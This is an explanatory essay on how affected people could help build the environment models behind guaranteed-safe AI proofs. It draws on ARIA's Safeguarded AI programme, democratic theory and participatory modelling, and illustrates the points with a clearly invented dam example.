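# Building models of an AI system's deployment environment with the people it affects

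## Environment models, safety guarantees and participatory modelling

An environment model, which many sources call a "world model", is a formal description of how an AI system's surroundings behave and respond to the system's actions. One family of approaches to AI safety relies on such models. Before an AI system takes over part of a power grid or a reservoir, its developers would use the model to prove that the chance of harm stays below an agreed limit. The proof applies only to what is in the model, so it doesn't cover a hazard that the modellers left out. People who live beside the reservoir may know about that hazard. Researchers in fisheries, water management and land-use planning have spent decades working out how to build models with such people, which they call participatory modelling. It is still largely an open question whether their methods can be used for the environment models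 behind AI safety proofs.

### What a guarantee consists of

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They begin by arguing that testers can find failures but cannot show that none remain. They use bridges as an example. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

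Their design has three parts. The environment model answers questions about what would happen if the AI system took a given action. The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, written in the variables of the environment model. The verifier is the procedure that proves, or at least bounds, how far the system meets the specification, given the model. Write M for the environment model, π for the system's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and F for the outcome that the specification forbids. The verifier then delivers a number b such that

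P(F) ≤ b, when π acts in M.

This number is the safety bound for M. Applying it to a real river also requires that M be an adequate model of that river, which the verifier cannot establish because it works only on M.

To illustrate the gap, suppose an AI controller works the gates of a small dam above a town, and the agreed limit is a 1% yearly chance of street flooding. Three groups have each modelled the river, and the developers' proposed policy for the gates gives a different result in each model. All the figures are made up, and those for ten years assume that flooding in one year does not change the chance of flooding in the next.

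| Model | What it adds | Chance of street flooding in a year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam operator's | (the starting point) | 0.2% | 2% |
| Farmers' | Drained fields speed runoff | 0.6% | 6% |
| Residents' | Debris blocks a culvert in autumn storms | 4% | 34% |
| Agreed limit | | 1% | 10% |

A flawless verifier would correctly pass the policy on the operator's model and the farmers' model, and fail it on the residents' model. The twentyfold difference between the operator's model and the residents' comes from one pipe under a road, and no amount of further proof on the operator's model would reveal it.

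The operator's model includes street flooding but omits the culvert as a cause, so its estimate is too low. Omitting a harm entirely does more damage. Suppose sudden releases from the gates endanger people who fish from the gravel banks below the dam, but no model has a variable for people on the banks. Then nobody can write the rule "no release while someone is standing there" into the specification, and the verifier could certify a policy that sweeps anglers away every summer.

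Dalrymple and colleagues' definition does not close this gap. It requires the model to cover all future effects "relevant to the safety specification", but the specification can refer only to what the model contains. A harm missing from both can therefore stay missing without violating the definition, so someone from outside has to introduce it.

### Over-approximation and the levels of environment model

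The main technical protection against a faulty model is over-approximation, which means using a model that allows at least everything the real environment can do. If a policy is safe under every behaviour in such a model, it is also safe in reality, because the model includes every real behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this in particular for human beings, whom nobody can model both accurately and legibly. The modeller lists what a person might do, rather than predicting what they will do, and the verifier has to check the specification against each possibility.

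The modeller can treat the culvert the same way. Instead of estimating how often debris blocks it, they allow for a blockage in any autumn storm, and the policy must keep within the limit whether or not one occurs. This reduces performance, since the controller might have to hold the reservoir low all autumn and give up stored water. Such losses are one reason the definition includes over-approximation with the proviso "if feasible". Over-approximation also can't account for a culvert the modeller doesn't know about.

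Dalrymple and colleagues argue, against critics who think the world is too complex to model adequately, that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world and that a model at least makes them explicit. They add that a model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A dam controller that decides once an hour takes 8,760 steps a year, so even with ε at one in a million, the model has a 0.9% chance of failing at some point in the year. Added to the operator's 0.2%, this exceeds the 1% limit. Someone also has to estimate ε, and an engineer who has never heard of the culvert will set it too low.

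The same paper sorts environment models by how much safety they would give if they worked:

- Level 0: no environment model. Assumptions about the world sit unstated in the training data and the code.
- Level 1: a trained simulator whose inner workings are opaque.
- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, that is, models of what causes what and how probably. Its makers can test whether it gives enough credence to particular models that people have written, such as those in the scientific literature.
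- Level 3: one or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps drafted by machine, which human domain experts have fully audited.
- Level 4: models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the fundamental laws of physics.
- Level 5: no environment model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

A single system can mix levels, with strict models of its sensors and looser ones of the society around it. For the land around a dam, level 3 seems the realistic aim. Even a perfect physical model of water would not show whether branches are lying upstream of the culvert, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that safety often depends on facts about initial conditions that nobody can deduce from physics.

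Much of the current work on "world models" is about prediction rather than cause and effect. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, observes that learned models predict well but often leave out operating assumptions, uncertainty bounds and safety constraints. Such a model may learn that collisions are more common when visibility is poor. An engineer who has to vouch for the system needs to know how a drop in visibility would change the risk, which is a causal question.

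At level 3, then, domain experts check the model by auditing it. The definition calls for collective deliberation when setting the societal risk criteria that the specification encodes. Dalrymple and colleagues do expect regulators and "society at large" to challenge a developer's assumptions once these are explicit, but they would be challenging a finished model and would need to be able to read it. In the dam example, the town would debate whether 1% is the right limit while engineers settle whether the risk is 0.2% or 4%. The engineers' question matters more here, because the policy would still pass under the operator's model even if the town halved its limit to 0.5%.

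A resident who has cleared a culvert every October for twenty years could count as a "domain expert", but the phrase doesn't require anyone to include her.

### Participatory modelling

Participatory modelling means building or evaluating a model of a shared problem with the people concerned. It has several traditions, which developed largely separately. Group model building came out of system dynamics, the study of stocks, flows and feedback loops. A facilitator helps a group draw the loops behind its problem, and a modeller turns the drawing into a simulation. Companion modelling began in the 1990s among French researchers working on shared natural resources. It pairs simulations of many interacting individuals with role-playing games, so that herders or farmers can play the model, object to it and see it change. The US Army Corps of Engineers developed shared vision planning after the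 droughts of the late 1980s. In this method, water agencies and interest groups build one computer model of a river basin and compare plans on it. The engineer Bart Kosko introduced fuzzy cognitive mapping in 1986. A participant draws factors joined by signed, weighted arrows (storms increase debris, debris increases blockage), and the diagram can run as a simple simulation.

None of these traditions was designed to produce models for a verifier. A fuzzy cognitive map shows the direction and rough strength of each influence, but it contains no probabilities, so it can't give a figure like 4%. Simulations from companion modelling or shared vision planning come closer, since one can run them thousands of times and count the floods. But the participants mostly wanted a shared understanding or an acceptable plan, which is easier to achieve than a bound that has to hold.

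In 1990 the political scientist Daniel Fiorino, writing about environmental risk, gave three reasons for involving affected people in decisions, and the literature still uses his terms. The instrumental reason is that participation makes a decision easier to carry out, because people more readily accept decisions they helped make. The substantive reason is that lay people notice things experts miss, which leads to better decisions. The normative reason is that people who bear a risk have a right to a say in it, whether or not their say improves the decision.

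The substantive reason matters most for a safety guarantee because it bears directly on whether the model is adequate. Evidence could refute the substantive and instrumental reasons, but not the normative one. Residents may be right about the culvert but wrong about the frequency, and if lay additions usually made models worse, the substantive reason would no longer hold. The reasons also lead developers to different choices. A developer who wants the best model would look for whoever knows the drains, even someone who lives on a hill, while one moved by the right to a say would start with the households that flood. A developer who mainly wants acceptance has some incentive to stop listening once people have agreed, which is why the instrumental reason has the poorest reputation.

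### Where the AI side stands

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of high-risk research, has backed guaranteed-safe methods with £59 million through a programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan centred on a "gatekeeper", a system that would use an environment model and a specification to check the actions of other AI systems. A large share of the attention went to the mathematics. The theory page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 projects, which share the goal of developing a set of formal languages for modelling application domains and soundly over-approximating them.

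In October 2024, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) called for proposals on "sociotechnical integration". It offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams from the economic, social, legal and political sciences, for up to 18 months, and reserved another £1 million for later studies of the programme's effects on society. The call divides the work much as the 2024 framework does. Domain experts get tools for developing environment models and specifications, while "diverse groups of stakeholders" get ways to deliberate about specifications and acceptable risk. Applicants could propose something else. One work on ARIA's reading list, by Martin and colleagues in 2020, comes from participatory modelling and proposes community-based system dynamics as a way of framing machine-learning problems, but ARIA cited it under deliberation about specifications and risk.

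ARIA chose six teams. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on the strand, their projects cover AI that follows the law (Institute for Law & AI), better formal models of society (Meaning Alignment Institute), governance of advanced AI research organisations (Centre for Future Generations), privacy-preserving safety verification (University of Birmingham and the CISPA centre in Germany), aggregation of safety preferences (Markus Brill, University of Warwick) and deliberative specifications (AI & Democracy Foundation).

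The clearest output so far comes from Brill's project. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should consent to, given how each person rates the options and which ones they find acceptable. They look for rules that reject an option when too few people accept it, when it disproportionately disadvantages a minority, or when a clearly better option exists. Their rule for minorities gives a group blocking power in proportion to its size. For example, a fifth of the voters can block an option if none of them accepts it and more than four-fifths of the options are ones they all prefer to it. On five datasets, from political elections to ethical judgments about AI, rules that lacked one of the three protections in theory also violated it in practice.

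Applied to the dam, such a rule could let the households near the culvert veto a gate policy that the rest of the town likes. But the rule uses people's attitudes to the options, and those attitudes depend on what people believe each option will do. Voters who approve the policy after seeing only the operator's 0.2% figure expect different effects from it than the residents do. Aggregating preferences fairly does not correct an omission in the environment model, so the omission still affects the result.

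Other work from the same circle is also about values and rules. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, a paper led by members of the Meaning Alignment Institute, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that preference rankings and plain text both represent human values poorly, and call for structured representations that keep each value together with the reasons behind it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates and examines a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe, who leads the law project, and colleagues that AI agents should refuse illegal actions even when these would serve the people they work for. The AI & Democracy Foundation's *Adoption* page describes the design of deliberative processes "for defining formal safety specifications". The Centre for Future Generations announced in *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home* that it has handed its work on advanced AI to a new body named Arq.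 All of this helps to decide what an AI system should be allowed to do, but none of it provides a method for finding out from residents how their river behaves.

The programme changed course while the teams were working. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ARIA was dropping its plan to fund a dedicated machine learning organisation. Frontier models had improved faster than expected, and Dalrymple now expected many of the needed abilities to arrive soon anyway. ARIA later cancelled the second phase of its applications strand too. That phase would have put guaranteed AI systems into physical settings, and the money now goes mainly to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page. Nora Ammann, previously the programme's technical specialist, took over as director. In December 2026 the open call on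 ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page was for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. That is far from physical systems such as dams, though water operations remain on ARIA's list of possible applications.

The May 2026 thesis is nonetheless closer to participatory modelling than the 2024 call was. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that as AI agents take over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and that people need to audit these with care. Ammann wants several tools, including one for elicitation, the structured drawing out of what people know, which should help stakeholders articulate assumptions as well as goals, even where knowledge is "tacit, partial, or held across multiple parties". The culvert fits that description well. The part of the thesis on society is narrower. It covers eliciting and aggregating preferences,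 and its test of success is whether the specifications come close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection, with no such test for the environment model.

ARIA describes no deployed AI system whose formal environment model was built jointly by modellers and affected lay people, though one may exist outside the programme. More generally, *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which treats AI systems as voting rules, finds that they often ignore democratic input or have no channel for it, and likens this to an extreme form of dictatorship. The nearest case at ARIA is a project on pharmaceutical supply chains led by the start-up HASH. Its team interviewed more than 80 people who work in those supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. This is substantial elicitation for an environment model, but the people interviewed were professionals, and ARIA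 does not mention the patients who go without when a delivery fails.

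## Who takes part and what makes the result legitimate

Before a team can involve the people an AI system could harm, it has to work out who they are. Political theorists usually start from the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to Roman law ("What touches all similarly must be approved by all"). The political scientist Robert Dahl, who gave the principle its modern form, thought it was very likely the best general rule of inclusion anyone would find. He also saw that it could have odd consequences, such as a city needing one electorate for schools and another for zoning, or people with more at stake claiming more votes. A friend in Latin America had even suggested to him, half seriously, that people there should take part in US elections.

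### The problem of scope

In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin argues that a rule giving votes only to those affected by the actual outcome is circular, because the outcome depends on who votes. His solution, restated in *Democratically Binding* (2011), is to count everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect. That is nearly everyone, so ideally the whole world would vote on everything. Goodin accepts this as an ideal and thinks over-inclusion does no harm, because people with nothing at stake would vote at random and leave the result unchanged.

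Developers building an environment model face a circular problem. They need to know whom the dam can harm before they can invite them, but the environment model is their tool for working that out. An invitation list based on the operator's model of the invented dam would leave out the households near the culvert and the anglers on the gravel banks, the people best placed to correct that model. Developers can use Goodin's wide reading as a search rule to list everyone who could be harmed under any gate policy the controller might adopt and any river behaviour that someone seriously proposes. Including too many people is a problem in modelling, though, because workshops have limited seats and hours. Sterling, Zellner and colleagues (2019), in *Try, try again*, warn from long experience of participatory modelling that trying to engage every stakeholder can take a lot of time without making it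 much clearer what to do.

Some people can also have more influence than others. Parents have more say in a school's parent–teacher association than other neighbours do, and Fung and Gray think the principle is often more naturally read as giving people influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* compares several ways of weighting votes. One gives each person a weight that matches their stake in the decision. Another gives everyone the same total voting power, to spread over many decisions as they like.

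Future people can't vote. Parents can act as guardians for their children, but Goodin doubts that this works over centuries. With two children per person and a new generation every 30 years, someone alive today would have about a thousand descendants in the tenth generation (Goodin gives 256, but ten doublings make 1,024). Nobody can be expected to take a personal interest in them all. Goodin would protect them through legal duties that a present majority could not legitimately vote away, perhaps enforced by a commissioner for the future. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, replies that we cannot affect people several generations ahead, so the principle does not require us to include them. This dispute matters little for a gate policy that the operator can revise every few years, since the future people concerned are mostly today's children. It would matter more if the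 town built houses on the flood plain because the controller seemed to make it safe.

### Finding participants and deciding who speaks for whom

Stakeholder analysis is the usual way of turning the principle into a list of names. Definitions of a stakeholder are broad. The Gulf Council (2021), a US fisheries body, quotes one from federal guidance that covers people with an interest in a decision, people it affects and people with influence over it. That puts the dam's owner and a flooded tenant in the same category. *Equity, Power Games, and Legitimacy* (Barnaud and Van Paassen, 2013) separates such groups by plotting how much the issue affects each one against how much that group can influence the outcome. The households by the culvert would score high on effect and low on influence. An organiser who invites whoever usually comes to meetings would probably miss them.

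The alternative is an open invitation. The New England Fishery Management Council tried this when it chose a catch rule for Atlantic herring. It used management strategy evaluation, in which analysts test candidate rules by simulating them on several models of the fishery before managers adopt one. The first workshop drew 64 people and the second drew 65 (Feeney, Boelke and colleagues, 2019, *Integrating management strategy evaluation into fisheries management*). Some were new to fisheries management, and Feeney and colleagues would probably not have thought to invite them. They included scientists from another federal agency, who brought data the analysts lacked on how much seabirds such as terns depend on herring.

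Open invitations have drawbacks too. Only about half of those at the second workshop had attended the first, so the organisers had to repeat earlier material. Feeney and colleagues also warn that groups with money can send paid representatives and "stack the deck". A dam team would benefit from combining the two methods, since an open call can bring in people nobody thought of and targeted visits can reach people who would never answer one.

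The people who take part may not be able to speak for others. Sterling and colleagues state that an individual cannot represent an entire group. In Solomon Islands, one of them found that some people with the most relevant knowledge did not want to lead, while some who did want to lead lacked the community's trust. When building an environment model, it helps to separate providing information from representing others. The resident who clears the culvert every October can report how often it blocks without a mandate from her neighbours, but she would need one to accept a 1% chance of flooding on their behalf.

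### Direct and indirect involvement

Participants can also join at different stages. *The added value of participatory modelling in fisheries management* (Röckmann, Ulrich and colleagues, 2012) calls involvement direct when stakeholders help construct the model, and indirect when they frame the problem, suggest scenarios, or review the model and its results. Involvement in the herring workshops was indirect by this definition, because the public proposed goals and rules to test but analysts built the models.

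Röckmann and colleagues conclude from four European fisheries that framing the problem together matters more than the modelling, and that stakeholders should join at the framing step. The EU's regional advisory councils for fisheries mostly joined much later, commenting on proposals that already incorporated the scientific advice.

Involving people early is particularly useful for a safety bound, because a reviewer can spot a wrong number in a model more easily than a missing pipe. Residents are likely to mention the culvert if someone asks how their street floods, but they may not if the operator asks them to comment on a finished reservoir model. Not everyone has to attend every stage. People who know something about the river that the modellers don't should help build the model. Those who bear the risk but have no special knowledge of its causes can contribute most when the group defines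 the harms and later sets the limit.

### Where legitimacy comes from

Political scientists distinguish legitimacy that comes from who took part (input), from how fairly the process ran (throughput) and from how good the result is (output). A process can do well on one and badly on another. Participants in the second herring workshop rated their chance to provide input 4.5 out of 5, but rated the workshop's success in achieving its goals 3.2. Only 19 of the 65 participants returned a feedback form, so these scores are a rough guide.

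A safety bound can be wrong even when participation is good. A well-chosen, well-chaired assembly could miss the culvert that a lone engineer with a camera could find. But when floods are rare, outcomes reveal little about a model's quality. Even under the residents' model, the town has about a two-in-three chance of going ten years without a flood, so a flood-free decade would hardly show which model was right. People therefore judge a model by who took part and how the meetings went. That is reasonable, but it gives a developer a reason to spend more on visible participation than on checking drains.

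### The dilemma of power

Suppose the dam operator, the farmers' union and a few tenants meet on equal terms. The operator has engineers and data, and the union has a lawyer, but the tenants have only their free time. Barnaud and Van Paassen argue that an organiser who stays neutral risks letting the strongest participants dominate and leaving the weak worse off than before, but that an organiser who deliberately strengthens the weak can be asked what right an outsider has to intervene.

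Researchers disagree about how organisers should handle conflict between participants. Some treat conflict mainly as a failure of mutual understanding and rely on dialogue. Others think dialogue fails where interests clash sharply, and want organisers to intervene so that weaker groups can press their case. Barnaud and Van Paassen propose that the organiser act as a "critical companion", who takes sides only as far as needed to give everyone an equal chance to be heard. The organiser states this aim and the assumptions behind it, and lets participants accept or reject them.

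The researchers acknowledge the limits of this approach. Nobody can state all their assumptions, and participants may be too polite or too intimidated to challenge the ones they hear. Openness can also conflict with strategy. In a dispute over a Thai national park, the researchers did not emphasise the villagers' empowerment when explaining the project to the park's chief. And people who reject the process take no part in approving it, so the organiser's claim to legitimacy rests on the approval of those who agreed to come.

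An organiser who favours weaker parties can partly answer the charge of bias when building an environment model, in a way that is not possible in a negotiation over land. The organiser can give tenants extra help in stating what they know without giving their claims extra weight. For example, the team could meet tenants separately, pay them for their time and help them draw the culvert into a model. Someone would then inspect the culvert. This help affects which hypotheses the team hears, but the team still judges them on the evidence.

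The answer is only partial because some claims are hard to check, and any group may exaggerate. Feeney and colleagues saw some participants overstate their preferences when they thought they were bargaining. A group that wants to stop the controller altogether could keep proposing hazards until no policy passes.

### The Utrecht heat transition

The Dutch government wants all buildings off natural gas by 2050. van Uffelen, ten Caat and colleagues (2026), in *How to build a campfire?*, describe how they worked on this with Noordoost, a relatively privileged neighbourhood of Utrecht, between February 2025 and April 2026. They wanted a form of participatory modelling that could deal with justice, including justice to people who were not there. The process had five phases:

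1. **Finding the issues.** The team interviewed 12 people (three directly involved in the neighbourhood's transition, six local professionals and three national experts), read policy documents and added issues of its own.
2. **Scoping the model.** At a three-hour workshop, four people from the municipality, three from a neighbourhood cooperative and three from the grid operator joined researchers, modellers and mediators. They found the proposed question about heat technologies too technical and replaced it with one about the most just way to deploy them.
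3. **Asking the public.** An online survey, designed with the municipality and the cooperative, had residents divide points among values and then choose policies while watching the effects on costs, inequality and public space. In total 635 people completed it.
4. **Building the model.** The modellers extended an existing Dutch simulation to the level of single dwellings and compared three extremes: every household chooses for itself, 90% join shared heat grids, or everyone gets a heat pump.
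5. **Reflecting together.** Seven stakeholders met the researchers around a mock campfire. Foam logs carried assumptions, survey answers and model results, which participants could add, move or remove.

In the model, free choice had the highest total investment cost and shared heat grids the lowest, but the grids took up the most public space above ground. At the last workshop, participants moved an arrow along a scale from individual freedom to steering people towards a quick transition. It started at 6.42 out of 10 and ended much further towards steering. The municipality felt that its mandate was stronger, and the cooperative reported that the process had got things moving. Some participants were frustrated that the process produced no clear policy, though the researchers had not aimed for one.

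Van Uffelen and colleagues argue that acceptance by participants does not make an outcome just, because preferences can rest on false beliefs or narrow interests, and distant people and future generations are not there to object. Their own study offers some evidence of this. Before seeing the model's results, seven of the twelve people polled expected heat pumps to be cheapest for the neighbourhood and only two expected heat grids to be, although the model's cost figure left out what households themselves would pay. The local partners opposed opening the survey to the rest of the city, so other neighbourhoods had no say in how to share the costs. Even within Noordoost, the survey over-represented men, homeowners, retired people, people over 45 and highly educated people, and only about half of those who started it finished.

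The argument is more convincing than the remedy. The researchers wrote two statements to represent the world outside the neighbourhood, one on unequal responsibility for climate change and one on mining for heat pumps, and participants used both to justify more steering. Without a comparison group, it is unclear whether participants had become fairer to absent people or had followed the researchers' choice of statements. Workshop participants also came largely from organisations that would do the steering, and one reason they gave for it was that citizens "simply cannot oversee" the constraints. Residents who prized their freedom to choose were represented mainly by survey results.

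Acceptance still matters. If the people who would bear a risk refuse it, that is a strong reason to reconsider. But their consent covers only risks to themselves. If the town accepts a gate policy that sends floodwater to the next village, the villagers have not consented to that risk, and the safety specification needs to limit it whether or not any of them took part.

### Participation washing

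*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane et al., 2020) warns developers against "participation-washing", in which a show of participation makes a project look legitimate. It divides participation into work, consultation and justice. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (Suresh et al., 2024) gives examples of each. Participation is work when people's data trains a model without their consent or pay, consultation when a developer holds a one-off focus group, and justice when a community has a lasting relationship with the developers and helps decide whether to build the system at all.

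Participation in an environment model could go wrong in two ways. The developers might meet residents on three evenings, leave the culvert out of the model, and advertise the 0.2% bound as "developed with the community". Or they might include the culvert, make the town safer and sell the improved model elsewhere, without paying the residents or giving them a say in whether an AI system should run the gates. The second outcome satisfies the substantive reason for participation but not the normative one.

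Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, place the problem in a longer history. British colonial administrators in the 1920s ruled through local chiefs and used the chiefs' authority to make the system look legitimate. Today the worry is that companies will capture what communities produce. For example, more than 400 volunteers from over 20 countries worked on machine translation for African languages, and a firm with more computing power could turn their open results into products that bring little benefit to the people who speak those languages. Birhane and colleagues add that inviting people is not the same as letting them take part, and that the worst-off are typically left out. They also hold that participatory exercises run by private organisations "cannot stand in for democratic politics".

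They still conclude that participation in AI should grow, in forms that give people real power. One of their examples is a Māori project in New Zealand whose participants recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in ten days and then kept companies from getting the data. The right to refuse gave them some control over later uses of the data, which consultation alone would not have done. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) examines a more modest remedy, the use of brokers to manage differences in power between data scientists and the people affected.

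Outsiders also need a way to tell real participation from participation in name only. *Voices in the Loop* (2026) counts an AI project as participatory only if there is a documented way for affected people, community representatives or frontline staff to influence decisions. This test excludes projects that merely call themselves participatory, but a developer can still document a channel and ignore what people say through it. An environment model allows a stricter check because it is a formal object with versions. Van Uffelen and colleagues wanted key modelling decisions to be traceable to what stakeholders had contributed. At the dam, the developers could publish every claim the residents made, where it entered the model or why reviewers rejected it, and how much it changed the bound.

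Such a record would show influence over the model but not over the project. Sterling and colleagues suggest that if a group cannot have real decision-making authority, participatory modelling may not be worth the group's time. A developer that cannot offer this authority should still ask about culverts, but should pay for the answers and describe the exercise as consultation.

### Facts, values and who decides

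Participants can't change how often a culvert blocks by voting on it, and an engineer would be right to object if they tried. In Utrecht, participants judged the cost estimates too weak to draw conclusions from and set them aside, but in the debrief almost all of them said that cost estimates were still highly relevant. Setting the estimates aside did not remove the costs, just as a majority vote to delete a hazard from an environment model would not remove it from the river.

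But people can take part in modelling without voting on facts. In the herring process, the public proposed goals and measures of success, analysts built the models, four outside experts reviewed them in public, and managers chose the rule. Residents who bring up the culvert are offering a hypothesis that inspections and maintenance records can test.

Deciding which questions are factual is harder. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that mathematics alone cannot settle what counts as safe, so developers and stakeholders have to deliberate about it. Some choices that look technical also involve value judgements. In one project that Sterling and colleagues describe, modellers had defined flooding as a particular depth of water. Participants pointed out that what counts as flooding depends on who and where you are, and the team let users set the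 depth. The herring models covered the whole stock, from Maine to New Jersey, one year at a time, but some participants feared that intense fishing could empty a few square miles for days or weeks. Several walked out of the first workshop when they realised it would not address this. The analysts had a sound technical reason for their choice, because they lacked the data for a finer scale, but it still kept the harm that one group feared out of the results.

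Standards of evidence are mixed in the same way. How often the culvert has blocked is a fact. How sure the modellers must be before they ignore it depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. For the invented dam, a reasonable division might look like this:

| Question | Kind | Who can raise it | Who should settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does debris block the culvert? | Factual | Anyone | Independent reviewers, using inspections and records |
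| How deep must water be to count as a flood? | Value | Households that flood | The elected council, after hearing them |
| Does the model include people on the gravel banks? | Mixed | Anyone who fears the harm | Included, unless reviewers show that releases cannot endanger them |
| How strong must the evidence be before modellers drop a hazard? | Mixed | Anyone | The council sets the standard and reviewers apply it |
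| Is a 1% yearly chance of flooding acceptable? | Value | The town and people downstream | The council, within limits that protect minorities |

The council appears here for the reason Birhane and colleagues give: participants in a workshop are guests, whereas citizens have a right to hold those who govern them to account. The limits on the council follow from Goodin's argument that some protections belong to democracy itself. Without such limits, the rest of the town could outvote the few streets near the culvert. (How to combine people's differing attitudes to risk is a further problem.)

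If the operator appoints the reviewers, it regains control of the factual questions. Feeney and colleagues recommend outside facilitators, and their own lead facilitator came from outside New England. They also recommend bringing in several external scientists, so that a few insiders do not seem to be the arbiters. At the dam, the residents and the operator could each have a veto over the appointments.

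### General-purpose AI

The search for people affected by a dam can be limited to the valley around it, but general-purpose AI has no such boundary, so Goodin's worldwide electorate almost literally describes the people it affects. *Participatory AI* (2025) describes a basic tension between participatory methods, which work locally, and commercial AI, which operates globally. Suresh and colleagues describe a "participatory ceiling" that limits how far communities can control general-purpose models. They propose an intermediate layer for each domain, between the general model and its particular uses.

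Contributors could instead supply parts of the system. In *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026), participants contribute specialised language models that work together as one system. The prototype used models that academics had already released, so its contributors were people who could train a language model. Most households near a culvert cannot train one. Even a language model that contained their knowledge would not be an environment model that a verifier could use.

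Guaranteed-safe methods have an advantage here, because a proof always concerns a system acting in a stated environment. The same general-purpose AI might run the gates of fifty dams, and people in each valley could help model their own river. A domain layer would save repeated work, for instance by listing hazards already found in other valleys, such as blocked culverts and people on the banks. It would also have to cover harms that people in a single valley cannot see. If the AI misreads the same storm forecast at every dam on a river system, the gates may all open together, and the combined flood would hit the people downstream.

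An assistant that answers anyone about anything has no bounded environment to model, and no organiser could list its participants. Fung and Gray describe a weaker use of the all-affected principle, a "democratic tripwire", which still applies here. If a decision harms the important interests of someone who has no influence over it, the harm triggers an investigation. Dobbe and colleagues similarly want stakeholders to have channels for dissenting from how developers have specified a system. Such channels can reach far more people than a workshop, but most reports will come from people the system has already harmed.

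## Turning what people know into a formal model

A modeller can learn a lot from a resident who says "the street floods when the culvert blocks", but a verifier can't use her statement as it stands. It omits how much rain it takes, how long a blockage lasts and how deep the water gets, as well as any mention of the dam. Modellers need several steps to turn such a statement into code, and at any of them they can lose part of what the resident meant or add something she never said.

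### From conversation to code

The group starts by agreeing on a question and a boundary. "How could the controller's use of the gates hurt someone?" helps people decide what to leave out, whereas "How does the river work?" has no natural end. The boundary separates what the group will explain in the model from what it will take as given. If the modellers of the invented dam take the amount of debris as given, nobody will ask where the branches come from, and the group may never hear that a landowner stacks cut timber beside the stream.

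Participants then list the factors that matter. Spekkink (2025) describes six workshops in which farmers, banks, nature organisations and public officials discussed what determines the ecological quality of the ditches in their area, and how those factors affect each other. Kim and Tokunaga (2025), in *Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping (FCM) Mental Models for Lobster Fishery Agent Based Model*, asked lobster fishers what influences their own decisions when they go fishing. Most people can answer that more easily than a question about what drives lobster numbers. Fishers can also help describe the state of the sea. NOAA Fisheries (2026), the US agency for ocean fishing, notes that when conditions change quickly, fishers often report anomalies before its scientists can detect them. The facilitator turns each answer into something that can rise or fall, so "the council" becomes "how often the council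 clears the grille".

The modellers add the arrows next. An arrow from rain to blockage can mean that rain causes blockages, or only that somebody thinks it does. Causal Map (2025), a firm that makes software for such diagrams, uses the second meaning. Its maps collect evidence, with a source for each arrow, and are not meant for prediction. In an environment model, the modellers have to use the first meaning, because the verifier will calculate with it. They should still record who supplied each arrow, so that they know whom to ask when one looks doubtful.

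To turn the diagram's arrows into a model that runs hour by hour, the modellers have to decide what the model keeps track of (its state) and how that changes (its transitions). For the dam, the state might be the reservoir level, the depth of water in the street, and whether the culvert is clear, half blocked or blocked. Each hour, the rain and the gates change these values. Writing the transitions raises questions that the diagram didn't, such as how a blocked culvert becomes clear again.

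Finally, the modellers put the model back into plain words and ask the people who contributed to it to correct it. They might read out, "A blocked culvert stays blocked until the council's crew arrives." A resident may reply that the neighbours usually clear it themselves with rakes, except at night, when they can't see how fast the water is moving. The modellers would then need a transition that depends on daylight. In the ditch project, the researchers asked some of the participants to check the combined map from the six workshops.

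### Four methods compared

Modellers have several ways of getting through these steps, and the methods ask very different things of participants.

| Method | What participants do | What the modellers get | What a verifier still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal loop diagram | Name factors and mark each arrow plus or minus | The feedback loops behind a problem | Amounts, timing, probabilities |
| Fuzzy cognitive map | Also give each arrow a strength from −1 to 1 | A rough simulation of what rises and falls | Units, timing, probabilities |
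| Bayesian influence diagram | Estimate how likely each event is for every combination of its causes | Probabilities of outcomes under each decision | Often, behaviour over time |
| Role-playing game with an agent-based model | Act out decisions, then criticise a simulation of them | Rules for how people behave | Evidence that they behave this way outside the game |

Causal loop diagrams are the easiest to start with. *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of lending based on credit scores. Repayments raise a group's average score (plus) and defaults lower it (minus). A higher average brings the group more loans and so more borrowers, who then repay or default. The diagram shows this loop, and a stock-and-flow diagram adds how fast it runs. Borrowers become a "stock",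 a quantity that accumulates, while new loans, repayments and defaults become flows measured in people per year. Small clouds mark the edge of the model, and whatever flows into a cloud has no further effect. In the dam example, a cloud at the lower end of the town would leave the next village out of the model.

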